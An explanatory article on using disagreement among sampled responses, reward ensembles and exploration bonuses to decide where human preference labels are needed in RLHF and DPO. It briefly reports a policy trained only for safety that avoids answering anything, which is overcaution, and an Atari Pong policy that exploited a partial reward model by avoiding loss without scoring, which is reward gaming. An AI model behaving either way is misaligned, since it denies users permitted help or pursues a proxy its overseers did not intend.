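# Using disagreement between sampled responses to decide where preference labels are needed

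## Preference labels and the idea of asking only where responses differ

Preference training uses human judgements of a language model's responses to change how it responds. It follows a long first stage, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing, and usually a shorter second stage, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. People then read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and each such judgement is called a preference label. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some newer versions do not use reinforcement learning.

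Preference labels take a lot of human time. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) allowed five minutes for comparing two summaries. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons, roughly the number one well-known summarising model needed, would take over four years of full-time work. Some of that effort is probably wasted, because when a model gives the same good answer to a question every time, comparing two copies of that answer teaches it nothing.

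One way to reduce the number of preference labels needed is to sample several responses to each prompt, measure how much they disagree, and ask people only where disagreement is high. Whether this works depends on why responses agree. Training may have taught the model what people want, or the model may make the same mistake every time.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The language model, called the policy in this setting, defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Sampling from it twice usually gives two different responses, and a person chooses between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the public dataset PRISM, where the two responses came from different models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added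 that political posts change and the user should check. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't record whether the name, the length or the caveat decided it.

To learn from many such labels, the standard pipeline fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with a response and returns one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, links those numbers to people's choices:

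P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a σ(1), or about 73%, chance of being preferred. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. In this example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so the scores shift further when they pick B.

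A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward scores are unreliable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning can both go. They start from a known result about the policy that best trades reward against the penalty. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

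r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained policy, π₀ the reference policy and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between two responses to one prompt. What is left, β times the log ratio of the trained to the reference policy, is the implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on the labels directly.

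Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A four times as likely as it was and B half as likely. The implicit rewards are then 0.14 and −0.07, which give A only a 55% chance of winning under the policy. For that chance to reach 73%, the ratio for A must exceed the ratio for B by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A factor that large is more plausible than it sounds, because the probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of probabilities, one for each word or piece of a word.

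Labels also differ in worth under DPO, which weights each labelled pair's gradient by σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the preferred one). The weight is about 0.05 when the policy already ranks the preferred response ahead by 3, and about 0.95 when it ranks that response behind by 3. In this example, a label that contradicts the policy's ranking gets about twenty times the weight of one that confirms it, but nobody can tell which labels will contradict the policy until people have given them.

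### Query by committee

Active learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to guess which labels will help most. It starts with a pool of unlabelled items and an acquisition rule, a formula that ranks the items by how much a label on each should help. People then label only the top-ranked items. Researchers test a rule by comparing it with a random baseline, which uses the same training and the same number of labels but chooses the items at random.

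Most work on disagreement builds on a rule from *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which uses a committee of several models to choose the next item to label. Each member is drawn at random from all the models that fit every label so far. The next item is one that half the members classify one way and half the other. Either label eliminates about half of the remaining models.

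A simple illustration is the game of high–low, in which a player looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming values and being told whether the number is higher or lower. The answers confine the number to an interval. Once that interval is small, most random questions fall outside it, where the answer is already certain. Ten random questions leave, on average, a sixth of the original interval, while ten questions that each halve it leave less than a thousandth. A committee's members scatter across the interval and split evenly near the middle, so asking where they split evenly comes close to halving it. A larger committee comes closer.

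In this game, and for a simple linear classifier known as the perceptron, Seung and colleagues calculated that error falls exponentially with the number of questions when a committee chooses them, but only as a slow power law with random questions. Early on, though, a two-member committee training a perceptron did hardly better than random questions. The calculation also assumes that some available model gets every answer right and that the answers contain no noise. Human preferences satisfy neither condition, because no reward model captures everything that people care about, and under the Bradley–Terry model the lower-scoring response sometimes wins.

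### What more labels can remove

Noise makes a model unsure in a way that more labels can't fix. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more information can remove. Their example of the first is a coin toss, where studying the coin further won't help anyone predict whether it will land heads or tails. A person who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary can settle it.

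A committee of reward models can help distinguish comparisons that are toss-ups from those where more labels would help. Suppose five models each give response A a 50% chance of winning. They agree that the comparison is a toss-up, and if they are right, another label would teach them almost nothing. Now suppose their estimates are 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%. The average is still 50%, but the estimates cannot all be right, and a few labels would show which to trust. The spread between models is therefore a better guide to where labels will help than the average estimate. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, gives the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. A single model is very unsure about the digit, yet its label teaches the model almost nothing. Gleave and Irving suspected that comparisons of summaries contain many such cases, with enough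 noise in the human choices to obscure whatever the model could still learn.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that uncertainty that looks irreducible can disappear when the data describe each item more fully. For preference labels, the missing information is often who gave the label. Liu and colleagues note that the basic Bradley–Terry model treats all labellers as if they shared one set of preferences. If half of them like short answers and half like long ones, their pooled labels look random. If the data also record who gave each label, a model can learn much of what looked random. Whether a label is worth buying therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to please an average reader or a particular one.

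### Three quantities under one name

The word "disagreement" covers several quantities in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

Sample disagreement is how far several responses drawn from one policy for one prompt differ in content. It takes little compute because it needs no second model and no reward model. Disagreement between policies is a difference between the responses of separately trained models, or of one model at two points in its training. Disagreement in a reward ensemble is a difference in how several reward models, or several output heads on one model, score and rank the same responses. The ensemble is the closest of the three to the committee in query by committee (1992), since its members are competing estimates of what people prefer. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), each ensemble member votes for the best of twenty responses, and the prompts that split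 the vote go to the labeller. DPO blurs the boundary between policy and ensemble disagreement a little, because every policy trained with it carries an implicit reward, so several such policies could score the same pair and serve as an ensemble.

Three invented prompts show how far these quantities can come apart.

When asked who the president of South Africa is, a policy whose training text mostly predates 2018, the year Zuma left office, may answer "Jacob Zuma" in all twenty samples. The samples then agree on a wrong answer. A policy trained on newer text names Ramaphosa, so comparing the two policies' answers exposes the problem. The reward ensemble might also expose it, but if all its members were built from one language model with the same outdated text, they may all score the wrong name highly. That would be a shared error, which disagreement between the members cannot reveal because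 they all make it. This is a real concern because *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found similar error patterns across all the members of its reward ensembles.

If two policies are each sampled twenty times for a four-line poem about rain, they will produce forty different poems. The poems will disagree widely by any measure of content, but the reward models may all score them about equally, in which case a preference label records which poem one reader happened to like.

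The third prompt asks whether to leave a secure job for a year to look after an ill parent. A heavily trained policy may give the same careful answer every time, with points on both sides and no recommendation, and a rival policy may do much the same. Reward models could well disagree about whether that answer is better than one that makes a recommendation, because earlier labels didn't establish whether people who ask such questions want one. More labels would resolve only part of the disagreement, since people who ask want different things. This comparison also never arises if the policy never makes a recommendation.

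If we use only sample disagreement to choose which of these prompts to label, we will label the poem and skip the other two. This is nearly the opposite of how a sensible person would spend the labeling budget. How often this happens with real prompts has to be measured.

### The first test with deep networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the starting point for deep models, though it involved no language model. Its policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. People compared two clips of a policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy trained against that model while the labels were still coming in.

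The system chose which pairs of clips to show people by measuring disagreement among three reward predictors, each fitted to its own random resample of the labels. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it planned to show, used each predictor to predict which clip in a pair people would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

Christiano and colleagues removed components one at a time to find out what each contributed. In one version, they replaced the variance rule with random choice. They averaged five runs for the robot tasks, with 700 labels each, and three runs for the Atari games, with about 5,500 labels each. The variance rule did not always help, and they wrote that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". They called it a crude approximation and would have preferred to rank questions by the expected value of the information in the answer.

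Later accounts of this result differ slightly. Gleave and Irving credit the rule with an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks, while Clarke describes gains on some tasks, no significant difference on others and harm on the rest. In the direct successor, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to choosing clips at random, because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed down the updates of the reward model. Their team included several of the original authors, and the decision by people who had helped build the rule to drop it seems to me at least as strong evidence as the count of tasks.

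*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That people who had helped to build the rule then dropped it weighs at least as much as the count of tasks."*

Clarke found that whether the rule beat random choice depended on how many labels the task requires for a good reward model and how often the policy produces an informative clip. When a modest number of random labels is enough, no rule can improve on them much.

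Another of the 2017 ablations, in which all the labels came from the start of training, had a clearer effect. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and in Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which produced endless rallies. Collecting new labels as the policy changed seems to have mattered more than choosing the right pairs to label.

The labels in these ablations came from a simulated labeller, a program that looked up the task's true reward and always preferred the clip with the higher reward. Most later experiments also use a substitute for human labellers, because comparing acquisition rules takes many training runs and each run needs fresh labels. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, called human judgements impractical for that reason and used GPT-4, while Singhal and colleagues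 used a fixed reward model. Gleave and Irving, however, used human labels on pairs of summaries, and their ensemble did no better than random choice.

Using simulated labels in place of human ones probably makes the rules look better than they would with people. Christiano and colleagues also trained policies on human labels. On the robot tasks, those labels ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where human labels did better. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and they suspected labeling errors and inconsistency between contractors. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. A program that reads the true reward labels close calls as reliably as easy ones, so a rule that selects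 close calls doesn't make the labels less reliable in simulation, but it may make them much less reliable with people.

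## Generating responses that differ enough to be worth comparing

People can only compare responses that a model has produced, so the source of the responses limits which disagreements any later measure can detect.

The responses to compare usually come from four sources: the starting model, sampled once before training; the current policy, sampled again as it changes; two policies deliberately made to differ; and a pool of many models.

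### Old responses, fresh responses and borrowed ones

The simplest option is to sample the starting model once. Training on the resulting fixed set of labels is called offline training. The starting model usually varies its answers more than the trained policy will, so its samples tend to disagree more, but these measurements of disagreement go out of date as the policy moves away from the starting model. The standard measure of that distance, and the penalty in the training objective, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model, and averages this over the trained policy's responses. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a value above 25 for one policy trained by reinforcement learning. At 25, a typical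 response from the trained policy is about 70 billion times as likely under that policy as under the starting model, so sampling the starting model again will almost never produce it.

Sampling from the current policy (online or on-policy sampling) keeps the measurement up to date. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules on a language model with nine billion parameters, using a simulated labeller built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. One schedule took every response from the starting model, another switched to a newly trained policy every 25,600 labels, and a third updated the policy every 64 labels. The schedules with fresher responses did much better than the fixed one. When the researchers also chose pairs by the uncertainty of the reward, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the results of 200,000 offline ones. Fresh responses don't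 explain all of that tenfold reduction, because the method also added a small positive constant to each training signal, and without it online training collapsed partway through.

Xiong and colleagues' comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of where the responses come from. They gave every method 77,000 labels from a reward model acting as a simulated labeller. Offline DPO used all of them on a fixed set of responses. The alternative used 25,000 on the fixed set and 52,000 on new pairs, collected over three rounds, in which one response came from the current policy and the other from the starting policy. The same reward model scored the offline DPO policy at 2.15 and the policy trained with new pairs at 2.67. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with new pairs 42 times and offline DPO 13 times, and called the rest ties. The preferred policy's responses were only about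 9% longer, so length probably explains little of the difference.

A third method in the same experiment generated new responses in several steps and labelled them with a reward model fitted to the original 77,000 labels, instead of collecting new labels from the original labeller. It scored 2.59, so most of the benefit seems to have come from training on newer responses rather than from having the original labeller judge them.

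A pool of many models gives the most varied responses. Builders of public preference datasets often sample several models on the same prompts, hoping to cover more of what a model could write. Disagreement within such a pool is between policies, so it can expose a mistake that one policy makes every time, like the outdated South African president. But much of this disagreement comes from differences in style or ability, and a reward model very quickly learns to rank a weak model's answer below a strong one's. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) object in *Self-Exploring Language Models* that collecting responses this way ignores what would most improve the particular model being trained.

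Some experiments combine responses from an existing dataset with newly generated ones. Zhang and colleagues do this, as do Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. Both start from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with two ranked responses to each prompt. They generate one new response, have a small reward model rank all three, and keep the best and the worst. If the new response ranks second, they discard it and train the policy on the old pair again.

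### Why a trained policy repeats itself

Preference training makes a policy's responses more alike, even when labelers disagreed. Suppose the starting model gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and A's reward is higher by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer A 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, the exp(r/β) factor that DPO starts from makes A e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as B in the best policy, so that policy answers A 99.3% of the time. Twenty samples would split roughly in half before training. After training, all twenty would be A in about seven cases out of eight.

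The same thing happens if the reward is wrong. If a few unlucky labels had put B ahead by 0.5, the policy would answer B 99.3% of the time, and its samples would agree just as often. High agreement after training is therefore very weak evidence that the estimated reward is right, because it depends on β and the size of the estimated reward gap. Training rarely reaches this optimum exactly, but it moves the policy toward it.

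Without a penalty, the best policy gives the same response every time. Xiong and colleagues mention a policy that maximises a reward for safety alone, which tends to avoid answering anything. Its samples would agree perfectly. Bai and colleagues point out that labels collected from a policy with only one response add nothing to what the data cover, so further rounds cannot improve it.

Changing the sampling settings can restore some variety. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If A and B in the example are single tokens, B appears in 0.7% of samples at temperature 1, 0.08% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 2. B's rate is almost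 a hundred times higher at 2 than at 0.7, although the policy is the same. A threshold such as "ask people when fewer than 90% of samples agree" is therefore meaningful only at a fixed temperature.

Raising the temperature can also lower quality. Xiong and colleagues measured reward at four temperatures and found that 0.7 was generally best, with considerably lower rewards at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for nearly every method. Extra disagreement at a high temperature may therefore come from responses that nobody would prefer and that the policy would seldom produce in ordinary use. Asghari and colleagues sample from the five most likely tokens at each step when collecting labels, but always take the most likely token when testing the policy.

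Drawing more samples helps only with responses that are uncommon but not rare. A response with a 5% probability has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in two samples, a 56% chance in sixteen (the number Asghari and colleagues draw), and a 64% chance in twenty (the number Singhal and colleagues draw). A response with a 1% probability has a 95% chance of appearing at least once only after 299 samples.

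### When sampling never finds the better response

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that sampling from the current policy can fail for a very long time. Their example has only two possible responses and a starting policy that hardly ever gives the better one. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, gets a label, updates the policy and repeats. Until the better response is sampled, it can't be labelled as preferred, and nothing in the training makes it more likely to be sampled.

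Under their result, for some starting policy, there is a fixed chance that every policy in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best achievable value by at least 1/8. This formula gives about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 and 36 billion when β is 0.005, and each round uses one label.

This worst case requires a weak penalty. At a β of 0.05, the same formula gives only six rounds, and the proof doesn't cover values above about 0.087. Xiong and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments, but the comparison is rough because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. The result matters most when the goal of preference training is to take a model well beyond what it could already do. In that case, the twenty samples may agree completely even though a better response exists that the policy has almost no chance of producing.

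### Pairing the policy with a second one

One remedy is to train a second policy whose only job is to produce useful comparisons. Xiong and colleagues set this up as a loop:

1. Fit a reward model to all the labels collected so far.
2. Find the main policy, which is the best policy under that reward model and the usual KL penalty.
3. Find a second policy that differs from the main one in ways on which the labels say little.
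4. Draw one response from each policy, have people compare the two, add the labels to the data and start again.

The third step needs a measure of what the labels leave open. The method assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, φ, such as its length or whether it makes a recommendation. Write v for the difference between the average features of the two policies' responses. The uncertainty about which policy is better is then proportional to

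√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ is a matrix that adds up, over all past comparisons, how far the two responses differed in each feature. Suppose past pairs often differed in length, so that Σ has an entry of 100 for length, but seldom differed in whether they made a recommendation, so that its entry there is 1. Two policies that differ by one unit in length then score 0.1, and two that differ by one unit in recommendation score 1. The second policy will learn to make recommendations, which is just what the earlier question about leaving a job to look after an ill parent needed.

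A constraint keeps the second policy from differing so much that it produces nonsense. Its KL divergence from the main policy, multiplied by the penalty weight, may not exceed the uncertainty that the comparison would address. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) explains that the main policy only exploits past labels, so it stops improving when new data add no information, and that the second policy is meant to keep the new data informative.

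Xiong and colleagues proved that, with this method, a main policy comes within ε of the best achievable value after roughly d²/(γ²ε²) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, and γ shrinks as the allowed size of the reward weights grows. The main attraction of the result is that the starting data need not cover the good responses. But the proof assumes that the features are known, that the reward is linear in them and that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem also describes only how the number of labels grows, and for a real network that number is too large to help in deciding how many to collect. With 4,000 features, d² alone is 16 million, and raising the bound on the weights from 1 to 5 multiplies the total by nearly 900.

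Nobody can compute Σ⁻¹ exactly for a deep network that learns its own features, so practitioners use substitutes. Xiong and colleagues report that Claude's developers paired versions of a model from different points in training, and that the Llama 2 team also varied the temperature. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) gives some theoretical support for pairing a newer policy with an older one. It proves that the two policies' combined shortfall over T rounds grows only as √T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that the family of value functions being searched contains the true one.

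Another substitute is best-of-n sampling, in which the second response is the one that a reward model scores highest among n samples from the main policy. The KL divergence of this best-of-n policy from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. This is a small shift, and it favors responses that the reward model already scores highly, whether or not those scores are uncertain. It also cannot restore variety that the main policy has lost, because it only selects from that policy's samples.

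In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues used either the starting policy or best-of-eight as the second policy. Their gains therefore support using fresh, differing responses in general, but the experiments didn't test the uncertainty formula.

Using two policies also changes what the agreement share means. If one policy answers "Zuma" ten times and the other answers "Ramaphosa" ten times, the pooled samples have an agreement share of 50%. A single policy that picks between the names at random could produce the same share. Distinguishing consistent disagreement between two policies from random variation within one policy requires a record of which policy wrote each response.

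### Favouring responses that the labels have not covered

A single policy can also be trained to move towards untested responses, without a second policy. This follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating an option as good when there is little evidence about it. The preference labels then show whether the response is better than what the policy already produces, and training moves the policy away from it if it isn't.

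Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, implements optimism by adding one term to DPO. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one, written ỹ, from the reference policy. After people have compared them, it picks the policy π that minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ | x) − Σ log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Both sums run over the rounds so far. The second is the ordinary DPO loss, where y⁺ is the response people preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected and π₀ is the reference policy. The first sum, which is new, is small when the policy gives low probability to the responses the reference policy produced. The coefficient α sets the weight of this first sum.

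A small example shows why the extra term leads to exploration. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy nearly always gives A, and the labels so far compare only A with B. One candidate policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. A is ten times as likely as B under both policies, and the DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so the loss is the same for both. The new term favours the second policy because it makes A less likely. That policy soon produces C, people compare it with a response from the reference policy, and the new label shows whether C's higher probability was justified.

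Xie and colleagues proved that XPO needs a number of labels proportional to C log|Π| / ε², again ignoring some factors, to come within ε of the best policy. Π is the set of policies that training can reach. C measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover everything those policies might write, so it can be small even when the starting model covers good responses badly, which is the case where online DPO fails.

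The proof assumes that Π contains the optimal policy, that every policy's probabilities stay within a set distance of the reference's, and that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The number of labels required also grows exponentially with the range of the reward. This is a general weakness of guarantees built on Bradley–Terry, because when one response is far better than another, nearly every label favors it and the labels give little information about the size of the gap. The proof also requires finding the exact minimum of a function with many local minima, which becomes harder as β shrinks.

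Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, arrives at almost the same formula as XPO by starting from the reward model. Many reward models fit a given set of labels equally well. SELM selects the one under which the best available response, tested or not, would score highest relative to the reference policy's responses. Replacing the reward with DPO's implicit reward turns this selection rule into a penalty on the log probability of the reference policy's responses, as in XPO. The guarantee for SELM covers a variant close to XPO, not the version the researchers tested.

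Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that existing bonuses of this kind, once combined with a KL penalty, steer the policy towards responses that the reference model already favours instead of encouraging exploration. Their own bonus corrects for the reference model's probabilities, and they report that it beats the alternatives on several models. XPO's theorem supports the opposite conclusion about such bonuses, but it requires a minimum that actual training only approximates. In SELM, Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the weight of the bonus moved the policy's responses towards higher rewards, which is useful but doesn't show that the responses became more varied.

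### Counting what the policy has already tried

Bai and colleagues measure novelty more directly in their method, Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO). It adds a bonus to the DPO objective that is proportional to 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times a response to a given prompt has appeared in the data and λ is a small constant. If λ is ignored, a response seen a hundred times gets one tenth the bonus of a response seen once.

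Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so counting exact matches would be useless. COPO instead estimates a count using random coin flips. Each time a response appears, COPO assigns it a new list of random values, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the list from the language model's internal representation of the response. If a response appears once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average square of its predictions is 1. If it appears four times, the best prediction is the average of its four lists, and the average square is about 1/4. The average squared prediction therefore estimates 1/N, where N is the number of times the response has appeared. Because the network uses the internal representation rather than the exact words, paraphrases can share a count.

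The theory behind COPO assumes that the reward is linear in known features, and it gives a total shortfall that grows as √T. The theory is linked to simple counts only when prompts and responses form a finite list with a separate reward for each entry.

All three methods improved on iterative DPO, which repeats DPO over several rounds with new responses each time. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 scores after the third round. AlpacaEval 2.0 is an automated test of how often a judge prefers a model's response to a reference response, corrected for length.

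| Method | Starting model | Iterative DPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| COPO | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2% | 35.5% |

Most of these differences are small. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by three or four points, which is more than every gain in the table except COPO's on Zephyr. The rows also aren't independent, since the DPO scores that Bai and colleagues list exactly match those of Zhang and colleagues. SELM raised Zephyr's score by 16 points, but plain iterative DPO accounts for 14 of them. Models supplied all the labels, so these results don't show how well people would judge the more unusual responses that a bonus encourages.

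On Zephyr, where COPO gained the most, the average response grew by about 5% between the second and third rounds while the length-corrected score slipped from 27.2% to 26.9%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages longer responses because these look new. The bonus relies on a count, which can show that a response is unfamiliar but not whether the unfamiliar part matters to anyone.

A novelty bonus could misdirect labels in a system that requests them where samples differ, because it can make responses vary in length or phrasing on prompts where the reward is already clear. A reward ensemble is less prone to this problem, as with the poems about rain. Singhal and colleagues compared the two approaches using equal numbers of labels from a simulated labeller. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 30,000 labels, both methods that used a reward ensemble outperformed COPO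 and online DPO, although the researchers had to adapt COPO to a setting it was not built for.

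## Measuring how far the responses disagree

An acquisition rule needs a single number for how much the responses to a prompt disagree. Researchers compute this number in several ways, which can rank the same prompts very differently.

One example can illustrate most of the measures. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and we sample eight responses from the policy. Five recommend cold water and detergent, two recommend salt, and one recommends hydrogen peroxide.

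### The agreement share

The simplest measure is the fraction of responses that give the most common answer:

agreement share = max n_k / N

Here n_k is the number of responses that give answer k, and N is the total number of responses. For the wine stain, the value is 5/8, or 0.625. When answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, a program can count them directly. Free text requires a method for deciding which responses count as the same answer.

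The agreement share does not depend on how the remaining responses are spread. Splits of 5-3, 5-2-1 and 5-1-1-1 all score 0.625, although the first contains two different answers and the last contains four.

The agreement share also varies a lot by chance. If an answer has a long-run probability p, the standard error of its share in N samples is √(p(1 − p)/N). Suppose the policy's true probabilities for the three remedies are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and a rule skips any prompt whose agreement share is 80% or more. The rule should always send this prompt to people, but it will often skip it because of chance variation in the samples.

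| Samples | Standard error of the share | Chance of wrongly skipping the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.6% |

In a pool of 10,000 such prompts, the rule would skip about 4,000 with five samples and about 60 with fifty. Small samples also make the policy look more consistent than it is. With five samples, the agreement share averages 0.67 instead of 0.625, because chance tends to inflate the share of whichever answer comes up most often.

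### Entropy over meanings

Entropy takes every answer into account. If p_k is the share of responses that give answer k, then

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

The entropy is 0 when all the responses agree and ln 8, or 2.08, when all eight differ. The 5-2-1 split gives 0.90, compared with 0.66 for 5-3 and 1.07 for 5-1-1-1. These values are in nats, which use natural logarithms. In bits, which use base 2, the 5-2-1 split gives 1.30, so a threshold copied from another project can't be applied without knowing its unit. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) marks questions as highly uncertain above 0.89. That threshold is probably in bits, since one of the paper's examples is a 5-5 split, which gives only 0.69 in nats.

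The hard part is grouping free text by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed a method for this in *Semantic Uncertainty* and called the resulting measure semantic entropy. They sample several responses and group two together if each can be inferred from the other (mutual entailment). A small classifier trained on pairs of sentences judges this, with the question included in its input because "Paris" means little without it. They then add up the language model's probabilities for the responses in each group and take the entropy of the totals. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over wordings and 0.33 over meanings. When the model's probabilities are unavailable, counts can replace them, as in the wine-stain example.

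On 300 pairs that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time for one set of short questions and 95.5% for another. Long responses are harder to group. A response that recommends cold water and detergent and adds a tip about drying entails the same response without the tip, but not the other way round, so the strict rule puts them in separate groups. If every long response gets its own group, every prompt scores 2.08 and the measure can't rank them. This is a serious problem for preference labels, because people mostly compare responses of a paragraph or more.

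Entropy can also be high when a question has more than one defensible answer. Nan and colleagues asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some responses named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over then. A preference label between them would mostly record how one labeler understood "in 1920".

### Why a few samples give too low an entropy

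Entropy estimates from a few responses are usually too low because they leave out meanings that don't appear in the sample. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* by comparing estimates from small samples with estimates from 100 responses. They then adapted a correction that ecologists use for the same problem when counting species.

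The basic version of the correction starts from the answers that appear exactly once. The fraction of samples that are such singletons estimates the chance that the next sample will be something new. In the wine-stain example there is one singleton in eight, so about 1/8 of the probability probably belongs to remedies that haven't appeared. The correction shrinks each observed share to q_k = (7/8) p_k and calculates

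H ≈ −Σ q_k ln q_k / (1 − (1 − q_k)^N)

The denominator is the chance that an answer with probability q_k appears at least once in N samples. Dividing by it gives rare answers extra weight, to make up for other rare answers the sample missed. The estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.12.

McCabe and colleagues improved on this by combining the singleton count with a second estimate of how many meanings exist. With ten samples, their estimate came closest to the 100-sample value for all five models on all four question sets. On biomedical questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it cut the mean squared error from 2.04 to 0.73.

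The basic correction fails when all the responses differ, because every sample is then a singleton and the formula becomes 0/0. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, avoid this by starting with a guess at how much probability belongs to unseen answers. They shrink the observed shares to make room for that probability and spread it over an estimated number of unseen answers. They then calculate how much probability a fresh sample of the same size would be expected to miss, and adjust the guess until the two figures match. For the wine stain, with one unseen remedy, the two figures match at about 12%, close to the singleton estimate. In simulations with ten samples, this method had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible answers than samples.

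Estimates of disagreement are furthest below the true values for prompts with many possible answers, so the prompts at the top of the ranking appear closer in disagreement than they are. If every estimate were too low by the same amount, the error would not affect a rule that only ranks prompts.

### Token probabilities and length

Predictive entropy skips the grouping and works on the exact wording of each response. In practice it is the average, over the sampled responses, of

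−ln p(y | x) = −Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where y_t is the t-th token of the response y. It needs the probability of every token, which commercial providers often don't return.

The summed negative log-probability grows with the length of the response. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token response recommending cold water and detergent contributes 4.5 nats, and a 200-token response with the same advice contributes 45. Ranking prompts by predictive entropy therefore tends to pick those that call for long responses. Predictive entropy also treats two wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as different outcomes.

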